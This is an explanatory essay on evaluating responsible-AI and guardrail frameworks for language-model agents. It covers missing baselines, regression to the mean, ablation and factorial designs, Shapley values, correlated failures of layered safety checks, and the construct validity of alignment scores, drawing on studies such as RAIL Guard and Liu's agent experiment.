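Unequal computing budgets have made systems of several AI agents look better than they are. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five arrangements of several agents on questions that need a chain of facts. Every system had the same allowance of tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first, except at the smallest allowance, which left almost no room to reason. Tran and Kiela explain that this is plausible because a message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, and may contain less. They expect multi-agent systems to catch up when a single agent handles long or cluttered material badly. FAIRTOPIA, which has a planner,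 an actor and an optimiser, should therefore be compared with a single agent on the same budget before anyone concludes that three agents are better.

For frameworks that rewrite bad outputs, the most relevant evidence concerns models that check their own work. Mirzaei tested seven reasoning methods on small models, making 36 comparisons against repeated attempts that used the same amount of compute. No method was reliably better, and ten comparisons were reliably worse, though only two of these results survived a correction for the number of comparisons. One method, Reflexion, retries only when the model rates its own answer wrong. The smallest model rated every answer correct, so Reflexion never retried. Any framework with a step that triggers itself should report how often that step ran.

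According to Yuvraj Verma, feedback can fail because a model that sees its failed program tends to copy it. Between 33% and 68% of retries after seeing the failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the model started afresh. Telling the model what had gone wrong had no measurable benefit over telling it only that the program was wrong.

These findings may not extend to stronger models. The harm shrank as models improved, and at 7 billion parameters self-repair and fresh attempts were statistically tied. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports a similar comparison on four models. Fresh attempts worked better for the weakest model, but self-repair did at least as well for the other three and used fewer tokens. The two methods also differed in how much randomness the models were allowed, which makes the result harder to interpret. Because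 the better method seems to depend on the model, a framework that relies on feedback needs this comparison on its own models.

### RAIL Guard's rewriting experiment

Verma and colleagues did run it. They took the 426 outputs that had scored below 7.0 and tried to repair them in three ways, with up to three rounds each:

| Method | Who writes the new version | Sees the judge's criticisms | Passed on all eight dimensions | Passed on the five "fixable" dimensions | Usefulness, 1 to 5 |
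|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying | The original model | No | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair | The original model | Yes | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Server rewriting | A safety-tuned model | Yes | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The abstract compares 96.9% with 49.1% and attributes the difference to "closed-loop remediation", in which the judge's criticisms guide the next version. But self-repair is also a closed loop, and it reached only 60.3%. Retrying and self-repair use the same model, so feedback accounts for about 11 points of the 48-point gap, or about 48 outputs. The other 37 points appear only when a different model does the rewriting. That model is also instructed to satisfy all eight dimensions, whereas the original models were told only to be helpful assistants.

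The abstract's other main figure also needs a baseline. Verma and colleagues report that self-repair succeeded on 86.6% of outputs when they counted only the fixable dimensions, which exclude transparency, accountability and inclusivity. On the same five dimensions, retrying succeeded on 79.8%, a figure that appears only in the results table. Feedback therefore added 6.8 points, which is still worthwhile because it removes about a third of the failures that retrying leaves. Readers who compare 86.6% with the 49.1% for retrying will probably infer a much larger gain, of more than 37 points.

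The benefit of feedback varied by domain. In finance, self-repair passed 72.9% of outputs and retrying passed 52.5%. In customer support they tied at 95.5%, and in education retrying was ahead by one output out of 14. The average final score was nearly the same, 6.71 with feedback and 6.72 without. Feedback raised more outputs above the pass mark without raising the average, perhaps because it made some of the others worse. Of the 169 outputs that self-repair failed to fix, 21 ended up with lower scores than they started with.

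The comparison with server rewriting also breaks the condition of equal outcomes. Average usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 when the safety-tuned model did the rewriting, so the 96.9% includes many answers that pass but help people less. With the data they already have, Verma and colleagues could count the outputs that passed and also stayed as useful as before. (Whether the score itself measures responsibility is a separate matter, for a later section.)

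Several arms, as researchers call the alternatives in an experiment, are missing:

- **The safety-tuned model without feedback.** If it passed 95% of outputs without seeing any criticism, the loop would be nearly worthless and the choice of model would explain almost everything. If it passed 60%, feedback would matter a great deal.
- **The original model with better instructions.** A paragraph describing the eight dimensions would cost almost nothing, and it might prevent many of the failures in the first place.
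- **An existing guardrail product.** Verma and colleagues argue that existing guardrails can only block an output, not improve it. Retrying represents that approach in their experiment, but RAIL Guard's own judge decided what to block. A bank choosing between products would want to see a rival guardrail flag the outputs, followed by the same retries.
- **A person.** Compliance staff could rewrite a sample of the failing answers about finance, which would show whether 96.9% is impressive.
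- **The unchanged outputs, scored again.** Some of them might pass without any rewriting.

### Regression to the mean

That last arm is needed because of regression to the mean. Suppose the town chose the street beside the school because nine people were injured there last year, when the usual number is five. Part of the excess was probably bad luck, so the count would likely fall next year even if the town did nothing. Anyone who compared the two years would credit the speed bumps with that drop.

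Verma and colleagues chose the 426 outputs because of their low scores. A score reflects the quality of the output plus some error by the judge, and outputs on which the judge was too harsh are overrepresented among the low scorers. If the judge scores the same outputs twice, the standard estimate of the second score is:

*expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean)*

Here *r* is the correlation between the two rounds of scoring, which equals 1 if the judge gives every output the same score both times. The mean score in RAIL Guard's first experiment was 7.45. For an output that first scored 6.8, the expected second score is 7.45 + 0.8 × (−0.65) = 6.93 if *r* is 0.8, and about 7.13, which is a pass, if *r* is 0.5. Individual scores vary around these values. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 0.44 and *r* is 0.8, about 40% of outputs that first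 scored 6.8 would pass the second time without any change to their text.

These are illustrations, because Verma and colleagues don't report *r*. The effect should raise all three pass rates, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between self-repair and retrying. It still matters for the pass rates themselves, because a manager who reads that retrying fixes 49.1% of bad outputs needs to know how many of those outputs were actually bad.

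To find out, the researchers could score each unchanged output up to three more times and stop at the first pass, as in the other arms. This check fails if the judge always gives the same text the same score, because its errors would repeat too. In that case, the researchers could reword the outputs without changing the content, or use a second judge.

Picking the top scorers produces the same effect in the opposite direction. Gideoni and colleagues studied automated searches for the best scaffold, a fixed sequence of model calls for solving a problem. The searches picked the scaffolds that scored highest on a few noisy runs over contest mathematics questions. When they repeated the evaluation ten times, the chosen scaffolds' scores dropped, and an apparent difference between two search methods disappeared. On fresh questions, all the chosen scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote.

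### How a missing baseline reads in print

A sentence that omits its baseline usually has a verb such as "improves" or "reduces" and a percentage, but no "than". Verma and colleagues write in their abstract that checking tool calls before they run "reduces unsafe agent executions by 33%". The full results show that the 33% is the fall in the unsafe execution rate from 10.6% with no guardrail to 7.1% with the checks and a chance for the agent to revise its plan. A simpler safeguard that checks only the agent's text lowered the rate to 8.1%. Compared with that safeguard, the reduction is about 12%.

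Sometimes the baseline changes within a paper. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares guardrails for agents with both no defence and a set of safety instructions. The introduction reports a gain of 2.8 to 7.7 points over the safety instructions, but the results section reports the same range as the gain over no defence. A company that already uses safety instructions needs to know which is right. McGreivy and Hakim found three articles that used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the body.

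A reader who can't find the baseline can write to the authors and ask:

1. What is each number in the abstract compared with?
2. Did the same model, with the same instructions, produce the results on both sides?
3. How many calls and tokens did each side use?
4. Who tuned the baseline, and how many settings did they try for it and for the new method?
5. What happens if you simply ask the model again, or tell it in advance what you will check?
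6. Did you choose the cases by the score that you later used to measure success?

### The cost of strong baselines

Good baselines can be expensive, and a new task may have no established system to compare with. Gideoni and colleagues spent over $70 per problem to run ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines, so they ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem. Limozin and colleagues retrained just two of the five blended methods, once each, and relied on published scores for the rest.

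But most of that money goes on the complicated systems, and the simple baselines that papers tend to omit are usually cheap. Asking again used the fewest tokens at every model size that Yuvraj Verma tested, and the whole study ran on one consumer graphics card. For RAIL Guard, scoring the 426 unchanged outputs three more times would take at most 1,278 calls to the judge. Having the safety-tuned model rewrite them without feedback would take at most 1,278 rewrites and 1,278 scores. For comparison, the RAIL Guard team ran 6,400 agent scenarios for its third experiment.

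Human baselines take more time to produce, but a sample is often enough. At ten minutes per output, a compliance officer would need 71 hours to rewrite all 426 outputs, but only ten hours to rewrite a random sample of 60.

When a task is new and has no rival systems, researchers lose only one of the four baselines. They can still compare their framework with the bare model, with the model given a paragraph of instructions and, in most cases, with the people who already do the job by hand. Where the best rival is unclear, McGreivy and Hakim advise authors to consult specialists and admit their uncertainty. They also think that journals should not reject a paper merely because its method loses to a baseline, which would make authors less afraid of running a strong one. Authors who can't run a comparison can still make a narrower claim. It is useful to know that a framework does better than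 retrying on four particular models, and a bank can then work out what else it needs to test.

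## Measuring what each component contributes

A framework that beats a strong baseline may still contain parts that do nothing, or harmful parts whose effects are hidden by the others. Researchers look for such parts by running the system with different combinations of components switched on, and what they can learn depends on which combinations they test.

### Five designs

| Design | What the researchers run | Configurations for five components |
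|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | The full system, then the full system without each component in turn | 6 |
| Adding one at a time | The bare system, then one more component at each step | 6 |
| Replacing with a dummy | The full system, then versions with one component swapped for something inert | 6 |
| Full factorial | Every combination of components | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Half fraction | A balanced half of the combinations | 16 |

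Removing one component at a time is the most familiar form of ablation. It suits an organisation that already runs the full system and wants to know what it would lose by dropping one part.

When components are added one at a time, the gain credited to each depends on the order. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes guards for an agent that researches a question and writes a report. With no guard, the defence success rate was 32.4%. It rose to 45.1% with a check on the user's request, to 48.4% with a further check on the agent's plan, and to 53.7% with every guard in place. The paper concludes that most of the safety gain occurs at the input stage. But the input guard was also added first, when there were the most failures left to prevent, and a plan guard added first might have produced much of the same gain.

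A dummy component serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. When engineers remove a component, they often change something else as well, such as the length of the prompt or the number of model calls, and a dummy keeps those the same. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on rewarding models for correct answers, reports that such rewards raised one model's math test score by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore appeared without any information about which answers were right.

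The same dummy did little to improve models from two other families and made some worse. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the first model had already seen many of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retrained that model on calculation problems it could not have seen, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement. A dummy's effect can therefore depend heavily on the model and the test.

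For RAIL Guard's self-repair step, a suitable dummy would be the judge's criticisms of a different output. The model would still get another attempt and a list of criticisms. If it still repaired about 60% of the outputs, the content of the criticisms would not matter.

### Two filters that do the same job

Removing one component at a time fails badly when two components overlap. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests, and two filters each stop the same 800 of them:

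| Filters running | Requests stopped |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 800 |
| B only | 800 |
| Both | 800 |

If two filters block the same 800 harmful requests, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the ablation table shows zero for both. A manager who relied on those zeros would delete both filters, and all 800 requests would get through. Adding the filters one at a time is also misleading, because it credits all 800 blocked requests to whichever filter was added first and none to the other.

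The opposite mistake happens with parts that work only as a pair. Suppose a detector flags doubtful answers and a staff member reviews only those. Neither stops any bad answers alone, but together they stop 800. Removing either one lets all 800 through, so adding up the two ablation results gives 1,600.

Researchers can catch both problems by also removing components in pairs. With five components that means ten extra configurations, for a total of 16.

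### Main effects, interactions and Shapley values

With results for all four combinations of components A and B, two short formulas describe what happened. Write *y* for the result, with the components that were running in brackets:

*main effect of A = ½ × [(y(A) − y(none)) + (y(A and B) − y(B))]*

*interaction of A and B = (y(A and B) − y(B)) − (y(A) − y(none))*

A's main effect is the average of what A adds without B and what it adds with B. The interaction is how much B's presence changes what A adds. For the two filters, A's main effect is ½ × (800 + 0) = 400 and the interaction is 0 − 800 = −800. For the detector and the reviewer, each main effect is also 400, but the interaction is +800. A paper that reported only main effects would make the two systems look identical, even though the bank can safely drop one of the filters but needs both the detector and the reviewer.

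Some statisticians halve the interaction, so comparing two papers requires checking how each defines it. With more components, the averages cover more cases. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, gives the statistician Yates's definitions for three components. The main effect of A averages four separate effects, one for each combination of B and C. The interaction of A and B averages two interactions, one with C and one without.

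The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is another way to divide the credit. Imagine assembling the system one component at a time and noting how much each one adds when it joins. A component's Shapley value is that amount averaged over every possible order, of which five components have 120. As a formula, for component *i* among *n* components:

*Shapley value of i = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [y(S and i) − y(S)]*

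Here |S| is the number of components in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i* (*Compositional RL*, 2026). This is the only way of sharing credit that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to what the full system achieves, interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never changes anything gets none, and a component's credit on several tests combined is the sum of its credit on each.

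For two components, the Shapley value equals the main effect, so each filter gets 400 and the shares add up to 800. With three or more, the two measures can differ because a main effect weights every combination of the other components equally. For three components, the Shapley value gives a weight of one third to adding a component to an empty system, one third to adding it to the other two together, and one sixth to adding it to each of the others alone.

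Shapley values are useful for dividing credit or a budget, but they are a poor guide to what to cut. From a score of 400 for each filter, the bank can't tell that it could drop either one without losing anything, but not both.

### Running half of the combinations

A full factorial doubles in size with every added component, so researchers often run a carefully chosen part of it. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five design features of small language models. It codes each feature as +1 when on and −1 when off, and runs the 16 combinations in which the five codes multiply to +1. Five of these combinations have one feature on, ten have three on, and one has all five on. From the 16 results, the researchers can estimate 16 quantities: the overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions.

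This smaller design cannot separate a feature's main effect from the four-way interaction of the other features, or a two-way interaction from the three-way interaction of the remaining features. Researchers have to assume that the three-way and four-way interactions are small.

This half includes the full system but omits the bare one, and the other half does the reverse. A framework paper needs to test both systems, so it should plan for 17 configurations.

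Designs for other numbers of components may leave more effects mixed together. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components of a coding agent using eight of the 16 possible combinations. This design separates main effects from two-way interactions but mixes the two-way interactions with one another. The best combination predicted from the main effects was not among the eight, so the researchers ran it as an additional test.

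### An experiment with every combination

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components in an AI agent: instructions to plan, access to search tools, a working memory, a format for structured reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The agent used a small Llama model to answer 100 questions that required combining several facts. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The agent scored 0.047 with none of the components, 0.210 with all five, and 0.284 with only the search tools.

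Because Liu published all 32 results, anyone can compare what the different designs would have found:

| Component | Gain when added to the bare agent | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

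Memory helped the bare agent, but the full agent did better without it. Removing planning from the full agent made almost no difference, so an ordinary ablation would not have shown that planning usually hurt performance. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tools alone and raised it by 0.094 when added to tools, planning and reflection.

Testing only half of the component combinations, known as a half fraction, could have misled Liu. The largest interaction in the data was among tools, reasoning and reflection. Adding either reasoning or reflection to the tools-only agent hurt its performance, but adding both hurt it much less. A half fraction could not have separated this effect from the interaction between planning and memory. Liu reports the three-way interaction as exploratory because the estimate is very uncertain.

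On school mathematics problems, the best agent combined tools, reasoning and reflection and got 43% right, compared with 24% for the full agent and 22% for tools alone. Liu writes that a developer who started with tools and added one component at a time would stop immediately, because adding any one component lowers the score. Liu's own results contradict this, since tools with reflection got 33%. The developer would have carried on and probably reached the best combination at the next step.

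The experiment has other weaknesses. The tools component included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it could hardly score, which inflates that component's measured contribution. Most results outside the main setting come from a single run. With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight configurations that Liu tried scored almost the same. The experiment also tested question answering rather than safety. Still, framework developers could copy the design and report every configuration, as Liu did. Testing 32 configurations on 100 questions each takes only 3,200 agent runs.

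### Layers that miss the same things

Multiplying the failure rates of layered safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each stop 90% of harms, each lets through 10%, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so only 0.1% of harms would get past all three.

Suppose instead that 5% of harms are invisible to every layer, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles. Each layer still stops 90% overall, so it misses the invisible 5% and another 5% out of the visible 95%, or about one in nineteen of the harms it could have seen. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is:

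*0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501*

About 5% of harms get through, fifty times the figure from the multiplication. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would lower this by about 0.01 percentage points. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that using several methods for aligning AI would add no protection if they all failed under the same conditions.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents' actions fail, both alone and in pairs. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that a guard should block. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened for 5.2% of the actions, or 29 of them. A set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to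 the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*equivalent layers = ln(share that every layer missed) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer)*

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Together, the two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers. The rules plus any one judge were equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1 layers, depending on the judge and on how Yang counted misses.

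A component's accuracy when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang also found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether actions that a judge referred to a person counted as caught. One judge, which referred 47 of the 560 actions, missed 1.4% if referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. Counting referrals as successes assumes that someone competent is there to receive them.

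These figures come from ordinary test cases, in which nobody was trying to get past the checks. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a dataset from an area they were not written for, so a layer that is independent of the judges can still miss many harmful actions.

Using models from different companies seems to help less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Kohli estimates the panel's worth with a standard formula:

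*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

With *k* = 9 judges whose errors had an average correlation of *r* = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. People also disagreed on some of the questions, so a judge counted as "wrong" sometimes just sided with the minority.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

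A paper on a framework with several layers should report how many harms got past all of them. If the layers are already running, this can be done with a table of which layer caught which case, without a new experiment.

### RAIL Guard's agent conditions as an ablation

Verma and colleagues present their experiment on agents as a comparison of guardrails, but it is also a partial ablation with three components: a check on the agent's text, a check on each proposed action, and a chance to revise a blocked plan. These are the percentages of unsafe actions that went ahead:

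| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text check | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Action check | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Action check and revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Revision needs a check to trigger it, so seven of the eight possible combinations of text check, action check and revision make sense. Verma and colleagues tested four of them. They didn't test the two checks together, with or without revision, or the text check with revision alone.

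The missing combination may well be the best one. If each check stops the same actions whether or not the other is running, the pair would average 6.6% at worst, when the two overlap as much as possible and the pair does only as well as the better check for each model. If they never overlap, the average would fall to 5.2%. Even the higher figure is below the 7.1% of the fullest version that the researchers tested. Chance differences between runs could change this, but testing the pair would take only 1,600 more runs, a quarter of the number already done.

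The pattern in the averages also reverses for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the text check alone left 2.4% of actions unsafe and the fullest version left 6.0%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude usually not making the tool call when it refuses in words. They conclude that no guardrail is best for every model, but they recommend making the action check mandatory in high-stakes domains and don't mention the text check in that advice. A bank that used this model and installed only the action check would have chosen the weaker of the two checks.

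The evidence that plan revision helps is weak. Agents revised a plan only 31 times in 1,600 runs, and the improvement was not distinguishable from chance in the researchers' test. With GPT-5.3, the unsafe rate was slightly higher with revision than without it.

### Adding safeguards to a team of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a wider range of safeguards on teams of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coder agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. All agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the task with five Claude models. Teams generally caught fewer cases than a single agent given the whole job. With Mythos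 Preview, the most capable of the five, the gap was 59 percentage points.

Several sensible safeguards didn't reliably close the gap. Agents reviewed one another's code in three arrangements, each tried with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and none of the six versions worked. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. So did combining a safety lead with a written description of what a safe system had to do, which the manager prepared before dividing up the work.

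The researchers tested the document and the lead separately and together, so these runs form a small factorial experiment. They ran the same conditions on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. The first three rows below are their estimates of the gain over a team with neither safeguard, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rows follow from the formulas above.

| | Sepsis program | News recommender |
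|---|---|---|
| Document only | +0.152 | +0.053 |
| Safety lead only | +0.264 | +0.015 |
| Both | +0.318 | +0.085 |
| Main effect of the document | +0.103 | +0.062 |
| Main effect of the lead | +0.215 | +0.024 |
| Interaction | −0.098 | +0.017 |

The lead contributed most on the sepsis task, and the document contributed most on the recommender task. Using both was the safest choice, but a company that could afford only one would have to choose based on its task.

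Part of the negative interaction on the sepsis task, which looks like redundancy, comes from the scale's upper limit of 1. With Mythos Preview, the document alone added 0.535 and the lead alone added 0.789. These gains sum to 1.324, so they could not have added in full even if the two components worked in entirely different ways. Readers should check for a ceiling like this before concluding that two components do the same job.

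Srinivasan and colleagues also examined why each safeguard worked. In the sepsis task, they attribute 76% of the lead's gain to three behaviours: testing the whole program, noticing that it missed patients, and trying to fix it. They attribute only 6% of the document's gain to these behaviours, and infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own parts. They caution that these percentages are weaker evidence than the gains themselves, because they assigned the safeguards at random but only observed the behaviours.

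Two details of the design are worth copying. The researchers included a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, to check that a safeguard had more effect than a mention of safety. They also reported costs alongside safety. This matters because a component can raise the safety score just by spending more money, as when a program catches every case of sepsis by treating every patient.

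### Finding the ablations that are missing

Peer reviewers often complain about missing ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) searched the reviews of about 22,800 papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In 5,960 cases, a reviewer had asked for a specific ablation missing from the paper. The requests were mostly reasonable. For 41 of 50 sampled papers, the researchers accepted the suggestion and added the experiment in their reply or a later version.

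Abramovich and Chechik also tested whether language models could plan ablations. In one task, the models read a paper's description of its method and predicted which ablations its authors had run. In the other, they read a whole submission and predicted which ablations reviewers would request. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average over the two tasks.

On a small sample of the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on a measure that rewards finding the real ablations and penalizes proposing others, against 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The models were better at suggesting which part to remove than at suggesting a good replacement, and often proposed changing a numerical setting instead. This is a serious weakness because 59% of the real ablations modified a component rather than removing it.

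A reader who can't consult a specialist can ask an AI model to list missing ablations, as long as they don't treat the list as complete. It also helps to consider, for each component in the framework's diagram, what simpler alternative could replace it.

### Choosing the parts before testing the package

Health researchers have a well-developed procedure for this problem. A programme to help people stop smoking might combine nicotine patches, telephone counselling, text messages and a booklet. Linda Collins and colleagues developed the multiphase optimization strategy, or MOST, to decide which parts of such a programme to keep. It has three phases:

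1. **Preparation.** The researchers write down how each component should work and set a limit, such as a maximum cost per person.
2. **Optimization.** They run an experiment on the components, often a factorial one, and choose the set that does best within the limit.
3. **Evaluation.** They compare the chosen package with a suitable control in a randomised trial.

Software developers could follow the same steps more easily, because they can switch off a filter instead of recruiting another group of smokers. The RAIL Guard team could set a limit on delay and cost per action, run all seven sensible combinations of its agent checks, and then test the best one on scenarios not used to choose it.

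The fresh test is necessary because of regression to the mean. Liu's tools-only agent scored 0.284 in the sweep used to select it, but averaged 0.233 over ten runs. Its lead over the full agent shrank from 0.074 to 0.056.

The optimization phase of MOST needs an outcome that researchers can measure quickly, which for a responsible AI framework will usually be a test score. If that score is a poor measure of harm, researchers will choose the wrong components even if they run the experiment carefully.

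### When to test only the whole bundle

Sometimes it is fair to test a package only as a whole. Some parts, such as RAIL Guard's plan revision, cannot work alone, so researchers can treat such a part and whatever triggers it as one component. When a law or contract requires the adopter to use every part, the only useful question is whether the package works. Parts can also require so few resources that dropping one would save nothing, which is one reason researchers have tested surgical checklists as bundles.

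Safety can be another good reason not to run an ablation. A hospital shouldn't switch off human review of live prescriptions to see how many patients come to harm. But it could run past cases through the system with and without the reviewers, so the objection rules out only live ablations.

Authors who test only the bundle should limit their claims to the bundle, fix its contents before the test, and record whether every part ran. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes software with several safety layers and sets out an ablation that would disable them one at a time. It leaves the full study to future work because the overall comparison "already demonstrates the collective contribution", which is not a strong reason to postpone it. One layer is built into the database and can't be switched off, which is a fair reason to leave that layer out. The others can be switched off,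 so the experiment would probably have taken little work.

A poor result for a bundle is also a reason to test its parts before giving up on them. On Liu's mathematics problems, the full agent got 24% right and the tools-only agent got 22%. A developer who compared only those two agents would have dropped the other four components for adding almost nothing. But two of those components raised the score to 43% when planning and memory were left out.

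## Checking what an alignment or responsibility score measures

A strong baseline and a full set of ablations can show which parts of a framework raise a score. But a higher score is evidence of a safer or fairer system only to the extent that the score measures safety or fairness, a property called construct validity. If a bank's safety score rewards polite disclaimers, the bank could choose good baselines, test every combination of filters, and still select the combination that is best at adding disclaimers.

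*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers mostly think of rigour as the correct use of mathematical and computational methods. A study can meet that standard even if nobody has shown that its benchmark, the set of tasks and scoring rules, measures what it is supposed to measure.

### From a word to a number

Suppose the bank wants its loan chatbot to be "transparent". Turning that word into a number takes five steps:

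| Step | At the bank | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Transparency | People mean different things by the word |
| Definition | The chatbot gives reasons for its answers and admits what it doesn't know | The definition omits something important, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine |
| Indicator | Its answers to 200 questions about loans | The questions are tidier than the ones customers ask |
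| Scoring rule | An LLM judge gives each answer 0 to 10 | The judge rewards citations without checking them |
| Aggregate | The average, combined with scores for safety and usefulness | A good result on one quality hides a bad result on another |

Errors carry forward. If the definition leaves out telling customers that they are talking to a machine, careful scoring later won't put it back.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A group of 29 experts then reviewed these papers using a set of questions. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model's behaviour matches intended values or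 rules, often targeted qualities such as "harmlessness" that have no agreed definition.

The indicators also had problems. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks solely from readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the results don't predict how well a model will perform on larger ones.

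Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. The review's percentages are approximate, since agreement between reviewers who coded the same 46 papers was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

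A scoring rule can fail even when the tasks are sensible. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

A program that labels everything unsafe has perfect recall. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that such a program would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Any new score is worth trying on a dummy that cannot have the quality being measured, such as a chatbot that refuses every request.

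### How weights can reverse a ranking

Imagine that the bank is choosing between two chatbots, each scored from 0 to 10 on three qualities:

| | Safety | Transparency | Usefulness | Average with equal weights | Average if safety counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.00 | 7.50 |
| Chatbot B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.33 | 7.00 |

B wins with equal weights. If safety counts for half and the other two qualities for a quarter each, A wins. If safety has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, A scores 9*w* + 6(1 − *w*) and B scores 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is 0.4, so A wins whenever safety counts for more than 40%. When a paper reports only the overall score, readers can't apply their own weights because they don't have the separate scores.

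Averages also let a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. If the law requires a lender to explain its refusals, A's high score for safety doesn't make up for a 5 on transparency. Requiring a minimum score for each quality would catch this.

RAIL Guard's overall score hides failures in the same way. Verma and colleagues report that 90% of outputs reached the overall pass mark but 93% failed on transparency, so at least 83% must have passed overall while failing on transparency. The success rates for repair on "all eight dimensions" therefore refer to a combined score, and a repaired output may still fail on several dimensions. Verma and colleagues do not state how they weight the dimensions.

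### Five tests of a score

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality, and most tests of construct validity come from their work. A reader can look for five in a framework paper:

1. List everything the definition includes and check that the benchmark has tasks for each item.
2. Ask experts to judge a sample of outputs without seeing the scores, then compare their judgements with the scores.
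3. Have two people rate the same outputs separately and calculate how well they agree.
4. Check that the score agrees with other measures of the same quality and is distinct from measures of different ones, especially general ability.
5. Check that systems with better scores cause fewer problems when people use them.

The fourth test checks convergent and discriminant validity, terms used in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, for instance, should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree more closely with each other than with rankings from benchmarks of something else.

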